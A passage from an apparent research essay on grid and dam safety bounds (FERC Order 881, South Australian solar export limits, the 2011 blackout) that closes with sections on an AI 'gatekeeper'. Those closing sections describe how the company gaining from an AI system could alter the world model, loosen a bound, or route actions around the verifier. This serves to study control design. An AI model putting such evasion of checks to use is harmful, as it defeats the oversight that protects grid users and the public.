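For American power lines, the pressure came from the people who pay for congestion. In December 2021 the energy regulator FERC issued Order 881, which requires line owners to recalculate their ratings every hour using the forecast air temperature. Grid operators must use these ratings for any transmission service ending within the next ten days. FERC reasoned that inaccurate ratings distort wholesale electricity prices, which it has a duty to keep just and reasonable. When it announced the rule, FERC (2021) quoted its chairman, Rich Glick, on the need to "squeeze everything out of our existing grid".

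FERC's order *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022) summarises comments from 56 organisations. State agencies, industrial customers, generators and renewable-energy groups supported the plan, as did every market monitor that commented. The body representing state regulators in MISO's area complained that grid operators and line owners were moving too slowly. Potomac Economics, MISO's market monitor, estimated that the new ratings would have saved $66.5 million in congestion costs in MISO's area in 2019 and $49 million in 2020.

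Line owners mostly accepted the idea and asked for flexibility in applying it. Owners in MISO's area argued that only a tenth of nearly 10,000 facilities had caused any congestion in the previous five years, so new ratings for the rest would bring no benefit. They also said Potomac's estimate was too high because Potomac had assumed that every line's rating could change with the temperature. Duke Energy expected part of the necessary software to cost several million dollars. A group of New York owners questioned whether FERC had the authority to regulate ratings at all.

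Not all of these objections were self-interested. Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, warned that without a cautious temperature assumption, lines would operate closer to their true limits. Bonneville was prepared to compensate by assuming weaker winds, which would lower its ratings, but a line owner that kept an optimistic wind assumption would gain capacity at the expense of safety.

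Other owners had adopted temperature-based ratings voluntarily. American Electric Power had used them for decades and cited financial and reliability benefits. Exelon used them at all six of its utilities and reported no harm to safety. In the area run by PJM, the largest American grid operator, most owners already had them. Utilities therefore sometimes improve their ratings even though they keep only a small share of the savings. But American Electric Power and other owners in PJM's area asked FERC not to require hourly updates, which suggests that they wanted to decide for themselves how to run the model.

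FERC kept the requirement for all lines whose limits depend on air temperature. It allowed owners to use a temporary alternative rating where safety required one, but grid operators must publish each exception on a website available to transmission customers. Owners must also disclose their ratings and methods to market monitors. FERC was concerned that, without this disclosure, an owner could submit an inaccurate rating and nobody could check it.

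### Delay and an undecided proposal

The order gave the industry until July 2025. According to Tsuchida, PJM announced in March 2026 that it was the first regional grid operator to have the new ratings working. New England and California were due to follow in late 2026, and MISO and New York by 2028. RTO Insider reports that FERC accepted a 17-month delay for New England.

These delays are weak evidence of reluctance, because hourly ratings require new software in control rooms and in the markets. Even so, MISO is among the last to comply, despite the savings its monitor has estimated. The generators and consumers who would gain most do not run the software projects.

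FERC has been slower still with dynamic ratings, which also account for wind. It declined to require them in 2021, opened an inquiry in February 2022 and published an early version of a requirement in June 2024. In July 2026, Tsuchida found that it had still not made a final decision. The same month, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives* that FERC's new chairman, Swett, was considering incentives for such technologies. Unlike a mandate, incentives would directly address the owners' lack of interest.

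Some owners have installed the sensors anyway. Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, put them on its most congested lines to add capacity until it can rebuild the lines or replace their conductors. The utilities it supplies own the cooperative, so they keep the savings. The sensors also do not displace a profitable construction project, because Great River still expects to build.

### A network company that wanted to know more

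In South Australia, the network company that sets the limit on home solar exports also pressed for the richer model. When many homes export solar power at once, they can overload local transformers and push the voltage too high. Network companies traditionally prevented this by giving each home a fixed export limit, often 5 kilowatts. As more homes installed panels, a fixed limit had to be lower to remain safe on the sunniest afternoon.

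Suppose a street has 100 homes with solar panels and its transformer can accept 150 kilowatts. A fixed export limit of 1.5 kilowatts per home protects the transformer at all times. But if only 20 homes have power to spare at some moment, each could safely export 7.5 kilowatts. To use that capacity, the network company has to estimate what is happening on the street.

SA Power Networks, which runs the state's local networks, now lets customers in congested areas choose between a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts and a flexible one that varies between 1.5 and 10 kilowatts. The company calculates the flexible limit from a model of the network and sends it to each home's equipment over the internet. If the connection fails, the equipment returns to 1.5 kilowatts, so the older kind of bound now serves as the fallback, as it does in the controllers described earlier.

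SA Power Networks was also among those that requested a change to national electricity rules, adopted in 2021, which made carrying customers' exports part of a network's job. Welfare and environmental groups made similar requests. The company had more to gain than most American line owners. With fixed limits, it would have had to refuse more and more solar power or pay for larger equipment, and either would have left customers dissatisfied. An error in its model would also probably do no more than trip a solar panel or wear out a transformer, which is less serious than the flood an error at a dam could cause.

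### When a failure creates the demand

The calls for better models after the blackout of 8 September 2011 had little to do with lost capacity. A technician's mistake at a substation in Arizona disconnected a major power line, and its power shifted to other routes, including a lower-voltage network in southern California. Two transformers there overloaded and shut down within a minute. Eleven minutes after the first fault, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico had no electricity.

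Several grid operators had planned that day with models that left out their neighbours' lower-voltage lines or used outdated information about which neighbouring lines and power stations were in service. Investigators from FERC and NERC recommended that operators extend their models further into neighbouring networks and exchange the data needed to keep them current. Better models alone would not have been enough, because software at the company that owned the two transformers had already shown that losing one would overload the other, but nobody was watching the display.

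A model demanded after a failure usually increases headroom, whereas one demanded to recover capacity usually reduces it. Operators who learn that a neighbour's fault can overload their lines have to schedule less power, as utilities did when they recalculated their limits after the 1996 blackout. At Lake Mendocino, the new forecasts allowed the operator to store more water. Both changes made the models more detailed, so detail alone does not show whether a system has become safer. A reviewer also has to check whether the new model permits anything that the old bound ruled out.

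### What an AI gatekeeper might face

Since no operator has yet worked under an AI gatekeeper, the following points are inferences from dams and grids, where people made the decisions.

Dalrymple anticipated the pressure in ARIA's original thesis of 2024, arguing that a safe AI system must be an acceptable substitute for less safe ones, because otherwise people will use those instead. His target was for the gatekeeper's early applications to provide more than 5 per cent of the economic value that an unconstrained AI system would.

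Bounds that add little to a grid's total cost can still remove much of the saving from AI. Robust power schedules usually cost within about 1 per cent of the alternatives, so existing bounds seem mild enough to meet the 5 per cent target easily. But suppose a grid costs £100 million a year to run with today's controllers, and an unconstrained AI system would cut this to £96 million. If the gatekeeper's bounds require headroom costing £3 million, the saving falls from £4 million to £1 million. The AI system then keeps a quarter of its value, well above the target, but the operator still loses £3 million a year. With headroom costing £3.9 million, the system would keep only 2.5 per cent of its value and miss the target.

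Operators of power grids and mobile networks, two of the thesis's proposed applications, would object to different assumptions. A grid operator would object most to wide bounds on wind and demand, for which good forecasts exist. In a mobile network, the gatekeeper might assume that every nearby transmitter is at full power, which would leave channels idle most of the time. The network's operator would then want a model of how people use their phones, which is harder to verify than a weather forecast.

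A gatekeeper could also make lost capacity unusually easy to see. The owner of a power line with a cautious rating may never learn how much more current the line could have carried, but a gatekeeper could record each action it blocked and the saving the AI system expected from it. At the end of the year, the operator could add up these expected savings but would have no record of the accidents the gatekeeper had prevented. Sonoma Water could see its loss in a similar way when a winter's water left the lake before a drought.

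At Lake Mendocino, the Corps could respond to this pressure by accepting a simpler forecast and a cap, and by keeping the right to refuse. An AI gatekeeper would have no equivalent safeguards if the company that gains from the AI system also wrote the world model. The company could shrink a residual or add a favourable assumption, and the verifier would then prove the system safe only relative to the altered model. Order 881's disclosure rule suggests a partial remedy, which is to let outsiders inspect the assumptions and every exception to them.

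### Loosening the bound or going around it

The easiest response for an operator that dislikes a bound is to claim a smaller one rather than build a better model. On the 100-megawatt power line, an operator could claim that the wind farms never change the flow by more than 3 megawatts, instead of 4, in five minutes. That would cut the headroom from 8 megawatts to 6 without any sensors or forecasts. Nothing would seem wrong in ordinary weather. But if the flow then rose by 4 megawatts several times in a row, the error would approach 8 megawatts, and a line scheduled at 94 would carry almost 102.

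Loosening a bound is sometimes justified. Tacoma Power, for example, checked decades of wind records before it assumed stronger winds. In a gatekeeper, loosening a bound might change only one number in a long world model, and the body that sets the limit would need to demand evidence for that change just as it would for a new forecasting system.

Operators can also bypass the gatekeeper for some decisions, for instance by letting staff approve whatever it rejects. The Corps' rules on departing from a manual allow a controlled version of this. They discourage repeated requests unless the applicants are working towards a new manual. Even so, Lake Mendocino operated under such exceptions for seven years before its new manual took effect. Each exception had a review and a cap, which an informal override at a control desk would lack.

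The danger of a bypass depends mostly on the actions that avoid the check. Suppose an unchecked action causes a serious failure one time in 1,000, and a checked one does so one time in a million. If the operator sends a tenth of its actions around the gatekeeper, the average rate is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. This is roughly 100 times the rate that the gatekeeper guarantees, and over 99 per cent of it comes from the unchecked tenth.

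A gatekeeper with a weaker guarantee of one in 100,000 would be about ten times safer overall if operators used it for every action. The body that sets the limit might therefore do better to accept a looser bound or a richer model than to insist on a strict bound that leads operators to bypass the gatekeeper. This would help only if it ended most of the bypassing. If operators still bypassed the weaker gatekeeper for a tenth of their actions, the average rate would rise to about one in 9,000, slightly worse than before.
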